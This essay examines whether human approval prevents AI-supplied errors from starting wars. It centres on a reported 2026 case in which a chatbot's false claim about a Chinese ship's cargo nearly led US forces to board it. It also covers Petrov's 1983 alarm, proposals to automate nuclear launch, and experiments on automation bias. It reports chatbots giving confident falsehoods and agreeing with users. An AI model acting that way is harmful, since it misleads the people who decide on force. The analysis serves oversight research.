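# Human approval of military actions that could start a war when AI supplies the information

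## The false report about a Chinese ship, and the terms needed to discuss it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search intercepted messages, read satellite images, flag possible threats and draft intelligence reports. The software makes mistakes, and a mistake can give a commander a reason to act against another state. The usual safeguard is to require a person to approve any use of force, but that person may be relying on the software's mistakes. Most proposals for further safeguards try to address this problem.

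The standard example has become a case from the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed it on 18 September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to an intelligence report circulating in the US military, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. American forces prepared to stop and board the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that its author, an analyst in a special operations command, had taken the claim about the cargo from a chatbot. The claim was wrong, and the officials called off the boarding.

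### From a cargo list to aircraft in the air

Going from data to a military act takes roughly seven steps: source data, analysis, report, circulation, plan, order and act. Real staffs blur these steps, but separating them makes it easier to see where the error came in and who was there at the time.

1. Source data. US intelligence held some information about the ship's manifest, the list of what it carried. The analyst put a question about this to the chatbot, which drew on public information and on classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions), according to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the fullest retelling of CNN's story. No account suggests that anyone had found the cargo alarming before this point.

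2. Analysis. The chatbot's answer was that the ship carried parts for a nuclear weapons program. One person was present, the analyst, who did not notice that the answer was false. Every later step rested on this one.

3. Report. The analyst used AI a second time, to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. The same person was present, and nobody else as far as the published accounts go. Schuler adds that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

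4. Circulation. The report went out across the military, and now it had many readers. Commanders treated it as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The analyst seems to have worked for Special Operations Command Pacific, while the ship was in the Middle East, so the people who would have to act on the report were probably strangers to the person who wrote it.

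5. Plan. Officers worked out how to intercept the ship, and armed personnel got ready to board. Plenty of people were involved by now. But a planning staff's question is how to stop a ship, and the report appeared to have settled what was on it.

6. Order. Military aircraft took off. Somebody with the authority to send them up must have done so, though no account says who, or whether anyone had yet given the final order to board. It was at about this stage that officials went back to the report, discovered the chatbot behind it and halted the operation.

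7. Act. Nobody boarded the ship, which sailed on. Had the operation gone ahead, people would have carried out this step too.

### How much of this is certain

Nearly everything public about the episode comes from one CNN story with anonymous sources. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints the paragraphs on who confirmed what. Four sources described the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said aircraft were in the air. This is decent evidence for the outline of the episode, but weaker evidence for how far the operation got.

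No official account has filled the gaps. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, whose story The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Even the three senators who demanded an investigation a few days later relied on press reports. Their letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), refers only to a "potential AI-hallucination".

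CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. One of its sources called the report "entirely false", but an outsider cannot judge what kind of mistake it was without knowing the true cargo. A tired human expert might mistake an industrial pump for a centrifuge part. Reporting nuclear components in a load of furniture would be a different kind of error, which a quick look at the manifest would expose.

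The origin of the false answer is just as unclear. A machine-generated error is any false statement or warning that software produces, and the cause can be bad data, a faulty sensor or an invented answer. The Maritime Executive treats this case as an invented answer, known as a "hallucination". CNN's wording, that the chatbot "inaccurately identified the material", would fit either an invented answer or a misleading manifest. The two causes need different remedies, because a better chatbot might invent less but would still repeat errors in a document it was given.

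Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that CNN's story does not explain how the error came to light. If a rule required someone to trace the claim to its origin before a boarding, then a safeguard worked, though rather late; if one officer happened to have a doubt and time to check, the military was lucky. Luck is a serious possibility because, according to CNN, different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. Accounts also differ on who caught the mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst, while CNN's text, as Slashdot reprints it, credits officials who "dug deeper" into the analyst's work. CNN's version is the one to follow, and it means that other people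 caught the error after the analyst had missed it twice.

The episode counts as a near miss, meaning an error that could have led to fighting but that somebody caught in time. How often near misses happen is unknown. The Maritime Executive notes that CNN's sources said comparable errors had occurred before, but no details have become public. The opportunities for such errors are increasing, since the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to put leading models "directly in the hands" of three million military and civilian personnel.

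AI may not be the main cause of the error. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming program at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating, "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers." Schneider said these officers never questioned where their data came from and never briefed anyone on the uncertainty. In 1993, with no chatbot involved, the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships shadowed it for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found no such cargo. Schneider argues that AI makes it much easier for an analyst to feel confident while seeing much less of where the data came from. An analyst who once had to assemble a case from several files, and might have noticed the contradiction while doing so, can now get a finished report with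 two requests to a chatbot.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe a control system as a loop: the system senses something, a decision follows, the system acts, and it senses again. Military writers use this loop to describe the person's role in the process.

A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot act until a person authorizes it. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, some warships carry a close-range gun with an automatic mode, in which it tracks and fires at incoming missiles unless the operator stops it. A human is *out of the loop* when the system acts by itself and nobody can stop it. An old example is the sea mine with a magnetic trigger. The terms apply to a machine together with the procedure for using it, so a crew can move the same gun from one category to another by turning a switch. A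 person who is formally on the loop but has only two seconds to object is, for most practical purposes, out of it.

By these definitions, the ship operation had a human in the loop. People were involved in all seven steps, and the operation could not have happened without their consent. No software could launch an aircraft or send a boarding party. The operation would have passed a test of whether a person approves the use of force, yet American troops would have boarded a Chinese ship to look for something that was not there.

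The chatbot was a *decision-support system*, meaning software that supplies information, predictions or recommendations to a person who decides. These systems don't fire weapons, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover them. Some are programs built to rank targets or predict an enemy's movements. A general chatbot used by an analyst may also be a decision-support system, but only because of what it is asked.

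Keating calls the affair a textbook case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily and to overlook what it has not flagged. The definition is easiest to apply when the same person uses the software and makes the decision. Here the analyst used the chatbot and the commanders made the decision, and the document that reached them apparently gave no sign of the chatbot. The term fits the analyst, but it fits the commanders less well, since they seem to have believed they were reading a colleague's work and could not discount a machine's answer without knowing that a machine had given it.

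### Why boarding one ship could lead to war

The *resort to force* is the decision to begin using armed force against another state. It differs from the choices armed forces make within a war, such as which bridge to bomb. This operation could have counted as either. The United States was already fighting Iran, and the American side might have seen a boarding as one more operation in that war. But the United States was not fighting China, and Beijing would have seen armed Americans on a Chinese ship as the first use of force between the two countries in this crisis.

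Each side could have cited some law. On the high seas, a merchant ship is normally under the authority of the state whose flag it flies, and a foreign warship may not board it without that state's consent, except in a few cases such as suspected piracy. But states at war have long claimed a right to stop neutral ships and search them for goods bound for the enemy. So both sides could have been sincere, the Americans in describing a lawful search and the Chinese in describing a violent seizure.

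From there, war could follow without any further error. A crew may resist, and somebody may get shot. China might send warships to escort its other vessels, and the US Navy would then have to choose between keeping its distance and continuing to stop ships. Neither government could easily back down in public. Each move might look defensive to the side that made it. This would be *inadvertent escalation*, a movement towards war, or towards a worse war, that nobody intended. Boardings have nearly led to war before. In 1861 an American warship stopped the British mail steamer *Trent* and took off two envoys of the Confederacy, the breakaway Southern states. Britain sent troops to Canada and prepared for war, and the crisis ended only when Washington released the men.

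Boarding the ship would probably not have led to war. The headline claim that the report "almost started a war" is the judgment of one anonymous person. Beijing would have had to make several decisions before a boarding became a war, and it had strong reasons to keep the dispute diplomatic, as it did over the *Yinhe*. The Maritime Executive expected a boarding to almost certainly cause "a significant diplomatic incident", and a broader conflict only in the wrong circumstances. That estimate is more believable than the anonymous claim. Even so, a boarding would have been a bad risk to take over a cargo that did not exist, especially since the region was at war, which made those circumstances more likely.

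In 2024 the United States and China said jointly that AI systems should have no authority to launch nuclear weapons. The boarding could have gone ahead without either government breaking that commitment, since the only nuclear element was the cargo described in the false report. The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI cover military AI in general and, as Schuler notes, make personnel responsible for exercising appropriate judgment over its use, but they did not keep the false report from reaching commanders. There are good reasons for a firmer rule on nuclear weapons. A mistaken launch can't be undone, and the Cold War supplied frightening examples. The most famous is from 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false and did not pass it on to his superiors. A nuclear launch is also easy to write a rule about, because it is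 a single recognizable act that very few people can order. Boardings are much harder to write a rule about, because navies carry them out routinely, officers fairly low in the chain of command can sometimes order them, and nearly always nothing follows. Applying the rule for missile launches to every boarding would bring naval work to a halt, but a rule that exempted boardings would have missed this one.

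Proposals for preventing such an error from starting a war fall into five kinds. Human approval means that a person with the proper authority must approve the act before it happens. Checks on the information test the claim behind the act, ideally through independent corroboration, meaning confirmation by a source that does not share the first source's data, sensor or software. Several sign-offs require more than one authorized person, and in the strict form, the two-person rule, neither of the two can carry out the act alone. An escalation threshold is a line beyond which only a higher authority may approve, and a military can set it by the type of act, its target or the strength of the evidence. Time to decide means a delay long enough for someone to examine the evidence, and the power to call off the operation after it has begun, even with aircraft already in the air.

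## What "a human in the loop" requires, and what it leaves out

People use the phrase "a human in the loop" for three different rules: a person must authorize the act, judge the information the act is based on, or carry the act out. Strictly, the phrase covers only authorization, but official language tends to combine all three. Historically, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), it meant that a person checked the output of the nuclear warning and command systems, dealt with technical faults and made the launch decision. Since 2022, American policy has promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions, which also covers judging the information and carrying out the act.

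A rule that requires only human authorization forbids a machine that starts the fighting by itself, such as a missile force that fires whenever a sensor indicates an attack. The rule permits everything that happened in the Chinese ship episode. A commander who approves after a glance at the screen complies with it. So does a commander who approves action a week ahead against anything that crosses a certain line, unless the rule states how specific the approval must be.

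Requiring a person to judge the information would have kept the aircraft on the ground until someone examined the claim about the cargo. But this rule alone does not require a person to decide whether to act. An officer could confirm that an attack was real, and a computer could then fire without anyone having decided that firing was wise.

Requiring a person to carry out the act sometimes stops errors, though it looks like the weakest of the three because a crew can obey an order that rests on a false report. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent an automatic order for combat alert to about thirty command centers of the Soviet missile forces. One center obeyed. The others recognized the order as a mistake and ignored it, whereas computers in their place would presumably all have complied.

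### The argument for human approval, and its weak points

The argument that human approval prevents war by machine error goes roughly as follows. A false report can start a war only if somebody acts on it, so if every such act needs a person's approval, that person can stop it. The argument assumes that the person can doubt what the machine has produced, has other information or time to get it, and is free to refuse, and that no earlier step has committed them to going ahead.

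The conclusion is only that the person *can* stop the action. A tired or trusting person may still approve it, and only experiments can show how often people catch a machine's mistakes. But if one of the four premises is false, even a conscientious officer may have no way to catch the error.

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) gives several reasons why it is hard to doubt an AI system. Tests can show that the system is nearly always right, but not whether a particular answer is right. It can make errors that human perception would easily avoid, so people have little sense of when to be suspicious. Much of its processing is also opaque, so asking for its reasons takes time and may not help. The usual remedies are to train people to be skeptical and to build systems that flag their own unreliable answers. These are reasonable,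 but they work best with poor systems. Podvig writes that Soviet operators doubted their warning computers because they knew how unreliable the computers were. People who use a system that fails once a year will probably lose the habit of doubting it.

**Other information, or time.** A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, puts the traditional window for verifying an attack and weighing a response at 15 to 30 minutes, and says that maneuvering hypersonic weapons cut it to less than 10. Nobody can investigate much in that time. But most acts that could start a war allow more. A suspicious ship is at sea for days, and Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, observes that even leaders considering nuclear use may have days or weeks. The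 objection that there is no time to check is therefore strong for missile warnings but weak for boardings. The extra days help only if there is a second source and somebody consults it.

**Freedom to refuse.** An officer may have the formal right to say no and still find it dangerous to use. An officer who wrongly overrides the machine is personally blamed, while one who wrongly follows it can blame the machine. Amoroso and colleagues expect this imbalance to discourage refusals. Petrov described the same imbalance in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), saying that if he had passed on the warning as genuine, "nobody would have said a word against it". However, commanders often cancel operations, for bad weather among other reasons, and a general has little to fear from canceling one boarding. Fear of blame is a stronger deterrent lower down the chain of command, where most of the checking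 takes place.

For human approval to be a real check, earlier events must not have already committed the leader to act. By the time a request for approval arrives, ships may have moved, the other side may have noticed, and a president may have made a public threat. Refusing then has consequences of its own. Leaders can also become committed psychologically. Under time pressure, they tend to "lock in" on the first ideas to enter the room, according to AI Frontiers. Planners can, however, arrange the early steps so that none forces the next. In peacetime, Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until leaders sent what Podvig calls a preliminary command. This opened the channels for a launch order without giving one, and leaders could still decide not to fire. But leaders will take a reversible step more readily than a final one, and an adversary that detects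 the step may start preparations of its own.

### Petrov's night shift

Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of a human in the loop who prevented a war. He was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the center south of Moscow that ran the Soviet early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off and a red screen showed "launch". A computer had classified a satellite signal as an American missile and rated the reliability of the alert "highest". The system then reported four more launches, and the alert changed to "missile strike".

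The satellite had probably detected sunlight. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out that the satellite, an American missile base in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment, so high clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight toward the satellite. A Soviet commission reportedly reached a similar conclusion, that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting.

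Petrov had some information independent of the computer's verdict. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, which if anything supported the alarm. But the operators could also view the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm a launch. Radar operators told Petrov that they had registered nothing. This was weaker evidence than it sounds, because the radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, perhaps 15 minutes before impact.

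Petrov otherwise relied on background knowledge. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) reports that he had learned in training to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, but the computer showed five. The satellite system had entered service only nine months earlier, and false alarms had happened before. The alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checking, which made him suspicious because he was not sure a real one could have done so in those conditions. Still, he said in a 2015 interview recounted in *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War* (Shuster, 2017), "I thought the chances were 50-50 that the warnings were real."

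Petrov's task was to assess the alarm, and he reported to the command center of the early-warning army that it was false. He had no power to order a launch or to block one. The computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and Podvig thinks it reached the General Staff. The popular claims that Petrov kept the warning from his superiors and that they would otherwise have launched missiles both appear to be wrong.

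Above him were the command centers of the early-warning army, the Air Defense Forces and the General Staff, and above those the political leaders. The Soviet Union also did not plan to launch on warning, that is, to fire before any enemy warhead had landed. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), Podvig's website, argues that the leadership would at most have issued the preliminary command, and that no missile would have left its silo before nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. An earlier false alarm fits this view. In January 1978 a commander showing off a radar station to a party official ran a training program that simulated a Chinese attack, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The army command center called it off about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody had started the procedure for retaliation.

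This account is more convincing than the legend, although the records are poor. Podvig relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, and the 2000 article he co-wrote described the launch arrangements of the time as unclear. Written procedure is also an imperfect guide to what frightened leaders would have done in the autumn of 1983.

The four premises more or less held on the night of the alarm. Petrov could doubt the computer, and he had a little other information and a few minutes to think. He was free enough to call the alarm false, though he later received a reprimand, officially for gaps in his logbook. No earlier step had committed anyone to a launch. Petrov judged the information but authorized nothing, so the case supports having a human in the loop only in the sense of a person who judges the information. It also supports a nuclear posture that lets leaders wait.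 If a country can still retaliate after being hit, an officer who thinks the odds are even can report a false alarm, because a mistaken report would not leave the country defenseless.

The commanders in the Chinese ship episode also met most of the premises. They were free to refuse, could still recall the aircraft, and could get better information. But they did not doubt the information they had. Petrov knew that a new computer had raised the alarm, whereas the commanders apparently did not know about the chatbot.

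The analyst's case fits the argument less well. The analyst knew about the chatbot, could presumably have checked its answer against the manifest, and was under no known pressure to accept it. As far as anyone can tell, all four premises held, yet the analyst did not stop the error.

### Control over advice as well as weapons

*Meaningful human control* is a term from the debate about autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 used it in 2013 to distinguish real control from a person pressing a button because a light has come on. Amoroso and colleagues propose extending the idea to decision-support systems, even though a person always makes the final decision when these are used. They argue that one of the person's main jobs is to catch failures the system cannot catch itself, and that a person without the means to do this has only the appearance of control.

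Amoroso and colleagues develop the proposal through two scenarios in which time is scarce. One is nuclear early warning, where a missile's flight time limits how long leaders have to decide. Advocates of AI in warning systems say that faster processing would give leaders more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that leaders would have to spend some of that time making sure the AI was right. In an invented example, if AI cut the processing of a warning from five minutes to one, but its answer took six minutes longer to confirm than the old system's, leaders would have two minutes less to think.

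People also had to check warnings from earlier computers, as Petrov's crew did, so the argument depends on how much more checking AI requires. Amoroso and colleagues infer from the general weaknesses of machine learning that the extra time could be substantial, but they offer no measurements from a warning system. An AI system that gave fewer false alarms might save time overall.

In the other scenario, commanders create the shortage of time themselves. *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* described this in investigations of Israel's use of AI to list bombing targets in Gaza, which relied on anonymous sources. One source said that production had gone from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Another described spending about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a strike, and a third said that superiors judged the staff by how many targets they generated. These choices were made during a war, but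 the same pressure could arise before one. A headquarters that rewarded analysts for the number of reports they produced with a chatbot would discourage them from stopping to check, even when no enemy action required them to hurry.

Amoroso and colleagues would require that decision-makers be in a position to do four things:

- assess whether what the system has inferred is true;
- form a considered and well-informed judgment of its recommendations;
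- evaluate the likely effects of acting on them;
- filter the system's information and advice.

To make this possible, they propose software that slows people down at high-stakes decisions, a clear division of responsibility along the chain of command, and training in how these systems fail. The ship operation would have failed the first item of the standard, so the standard is stricter than just requiring authorization. The standard would also have applied well before the final order.

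A state may use force in self-defense, but lawyers disagree about whether it is excused if it sincerely but wrongly believes it is under attack. A false AI warning could create that belief. Amoroso and colleagues find this especially troubling for nuclear warning, because a later court ruling on whether the mistake was excusable would not help anyone hit by the missiles.

The main difficulty is the word "control". *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) reports an objection from Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, who said on an expert panel in The Hague that the word assumes an independent human who oversees the machine and judges its work. In practice, people who have worked with a system's output for a while cannot separate their own views from its influence. The word also suggests that control is either present or absent, when having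 one hour or five to decide makes a great difference. Amoroso and colleagues set no minimum time, so a military could claim to meet their standard under almost any conditions. But taken seriously, the standard implies that if leaders cannot assess the truth of a nuclear warning in the minutes available, they should not have a plan that depends on acting within that time.

For the nuclear case, the Arms Control Association more concretely suggests keeping warning systems separate from the systems that authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and having a person carry information from one to the other. Every warning would then have to pass through a person, as it did with Petrov. This would stop a faulty warning from turning directly into a command, but it would not help much if the person passed the warning on without assessing it.

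Even a careful person approving a military action may have trouble telling where AI has shaped the information they receive. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many ordinary sensors, intelligence tools and networks feed or could feed into them. John Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in September 2025 that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but that it was "all but certain" to enter them indirectly. He warns of false confidence in the information that shapes leaders' picture of a crisis.

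Combining the outputs of several AI programs is dangerous because it can hide their errors. Suppose one program labels an object in a satellite photograph, another summarizes intercepted messages, and an analyst uses a chatbot to combine the two. By the time the result reaches a president, it may be a single sentence with no sign that AI was used. An error in the first label can spread to everything based on it, and the final assessment may look more certain than any of its parts. Shanahan wants leaders to know what role AI played in the intelligence they receive, and would require staff at least to disclose generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would give the president a reason to doubt an assessment, but it wouldn't show which sentence to doubt, and a notice that appeared on every document would soon be of little use.

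### The case for taking the human out

The freedom to refuse can also be a weakness for a government that wants others to believe its threats. If one nuclear power threatens to launch a nuclear strike on another, carrying out the threat would invite its own destruction, so the threatened country may reasonably expect the other's leader to back down. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

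Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that an automated launch system could make a nuclear threat credible by taking away a state's ability to back down. The system would launch even if the strike were suicidal, unless somebody programmed it to take this into account. A state could invade a neighbor, switch on a system that would answer any outside intervention with a nuclear weapon, and make sure that everybody knew. Some American strategists want an automated system for defense, which would guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders, on the theory that an enemy certain of retaliation won't attack. If the theory is right, removing the human from the launch decision could prevent a war.

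The evidence for the offensive version comes from three survey experiments described in *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025). British respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. They then read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin, followed by an explicit threat to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO sent missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces. In one version of the threat, humans would decide whether to launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russia's sensors detected the intervention.

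In a survey of 800 members of the public, respondents' estimates of the chance of a Russian nuclear strike were about 12 percentage points higher with the automated threat than with the human one. The share strongly opposed to defying Putin was 20% with the automated threat and 11% with the human one. A second survey of about 1,060 people used milder wording, without the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

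The third sample was 117 members of Parliament, who are closer to real decisions. They gave almost the same chance of a nuclear strike in both versions, about 39%, but their support for defying the threat was about 9 percentage points lower when a machine would carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or thought its novelty would give them a better excuse for backing down. In their 2026 article, they say more simply that automation made the threats more credible. That is true of the public's responses but not the politicians'.

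This is modest evidence that the temptation is real, but Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend giving in to it. The scenario also removed a practical obstacle by stating that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would have to prove this to its enemies and convince them that it had kept no secret off switch, though any sensible government would want one.

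The drawback of automation is that it removes all four premises, leaving nobody to doubt the warning, check it, refuse or turn back. How much this matters depends on the trigger. It would take an extraordinary error to wrongly set off a system that fires only after both nuclear explosions on home soil and the loss of contact with the leadership. The machine in the survey would fire when sensors detected a missile launch or strike aircraft. Sensors get such things wrong fairly often, and sunlight on clouds might be enough to set the machine off.

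The Soviet *Perimeter* system, often called Dead Hand, could pass launch orders to surviving missiles after an attack had killed the leadership. According to documents that Podvig cites, officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode that they would switch on in a crisis while notifying the adversary. The idea did not win enough support among the leadership and the system never ran in that mode, so a person in a bunker would still have had to assess the situation.

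### If no government would hand over the decision

That refusal supports the opposite view, that machine launch is a distraction because no government will ever allow it. The commentary in AI Frontiers argues that leaders do not give away the most important decision they could face. An elected leader who proposed doing so would face public outrage, and an autocrat is even less inclined to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch. There is also no data from a nuclear war to train such a system on, and adversaries could try to manipulate its inputs. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related purchasing requests from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

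On this view, the danger is that people will make the decision themselves, but in a hurry and with bad information. AI adds to this danger through faster weapons, forged images and exaggerated beliefs about what each side's technology can do. American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online.

This is a persuasive description of the present, more so than the fear of a computer that starts a war on its own initiative, but it is too confident as a prediction about every future government. Schwartz and Horowitz identify one reason a leader might gain by giving up control, and a regime that expected an attack on its leadership would have another. A ban on machine launch is therefore still worth having, because it may matter a great deal if a government wants such a machine and has little downside if none does.

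But the commentary also understates its own point about misinformed people. It says that leaders would not blindly follow a machine's advice "contrary to their own judgment", but the commanders who prepared to board the Chinese ship had no judgment of their own about the cargo that the advice could contradict.

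## Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Human approval can stop a machine's error only if the person notices it. Automation bias makes this less likely. It can lead someone to act on wrong advice (an error of commission), as the analyst did with the chatbot's answer about the Chinese ship, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). The opposite is *algorithm aversion*, in which a person trusts their own judgment over a machine's advice despite good evidence that the machine is reliable. Either tendency could be disastrous in a crisis. A crew might believe a false warning of an attack, or disregard a computer that correctly shows an approaching aircraft to be harmless.

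### What makes people trust a machine too much or too little

Workload is the simplest cause of automation bias. Checking a machine's answer takes effort, and a busy person can avoid that effort by accepting the answer without searching the evidence. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are especially tiring to check because their mistakes usually sound plausible. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), the people who checked such output for errors reported an overwhelming mental load, which may have affected the study's results.

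Polished presentation also discourages checking. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that fluent and persuasive language could make automation bias worse. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) describes a Princeton paper in which ordinary conversations with a popular chatbot affected people much as evidence for their existing beliefs would, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth". An analyst who asks whether a cargo is suspicious could get a yes mostly because the question suggested it. If the analyst then copies the answer into a standard report, any hint of uncertainty is easily lost.

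Fear of blame discourages officers from overruling a machine, but it can also give them a reason to refuse when the machine recommends an attack. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action.

Algorithm aversion has other causes too. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reviews research in which people trusted a machine less after seeing it fail, even if it was normally reliable, and less as the stakes rose. People who are confident in their own ability also take less advice. Petrov's doubts about a new and unreliable computer fit this pattern, although his doubts were correct.

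### Experiments with civilians, cadets and soldiers

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft from its features as their own country's or an adversary's. After most answers, they received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in training, and randomly varied whether its recommendation was correct.

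When the advice came from AI, participants who knew least about the technology changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with middling knowledge and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people in the middle group know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to see its limits. However, these figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they are better evidence of who follows AI's advice than of who is misled by it. Participants also had good reason to take advice, since they averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds with no time limit, hardly better than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

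In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. This time the researchers looked separately at wrong advice, and only in the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture would expose it. After adjustment for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 8.3% of the rounds in which it gave one, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser (8.5%) as for one still in training (4.6%).

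Training may explain the difference, since West Point teaches its cadets about AI and its limits. But the cadets were also much better at recognizing aircraft, scoring 77% in five practice rounds against the civilians' 52%. The difference remained when Kahn and colleagues took practice scores into account, though five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The civilians also took the survey three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used a chatbot.

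The results for algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct AI advice, are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, while cadets followed wrong advice in only 3.9% by the same measure. They conclude that ignoring good advice was much more common than following bad advice. But the 45% is probably too high. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, yet their total for the cadets, 516 rounds, almost exactly matches the expected number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, 44% of them with AI). If they counted all of those rounds, a cadet who was right at the start, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would count as having rejected its advice.

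Participants also had an advantage over the commanders in the Chinese ship episode because they looked at the aircraft and gave an answer before any advice arrived, so following wrong advice meant changing their answer. The experiment's AI was wrong about half the time, far more often than any system an army would keep using. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Officers who had relied on an accurate system for years might therefore do worse than the cadets.

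For the study *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of an AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants showed algorithm aversion. They were more willing to approve an air strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. According to Shereshevsky, more detailed information eliminated the difference. The study's abstract, which the security expert Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), makes the weaker claim that explanations reduced the aversion.

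This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer suggests. But it does not show that they can tell right advice from wrong, since a general reluctance to approve strikes would also block correct advice. The reluctance also depended on knowing that the information came from a machine, which the readers of the report on the Chinese ship apparently did not know. If they were like the Israeli participants, they would have trusted the report more than the same claim from a chatbot, so presenting a machine's answer as a person's work may be more dangerous than disclosing its source.

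*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes experiments run in 2024 in which people decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes. Some had the help of software that labels people, vehicles and buildings on the screen. In simple scenes, where participants trusted what they saw, the labels had no significant effect on their choices. The danger that people will accept a machine's mistake is presumably greater when they cannot see for themselves, as with cargo inside a ship.

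*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a chatbot study that comes closer to what the analyst did. The researchers planted false information in a chatbot's answers and recorded what participants did with the mouse and keyboard. People who resisted the errors tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently once they had verified the answer. Those who accepted the errors kept going back to the chatbot's response. The researchers hope software could use such patterns to detect over-reliance as it happens. But an analyst who notices an error may still not act on it. Washington Technology describes research in which users relied on an AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, a behavior the researchers called "cognitive surrender".

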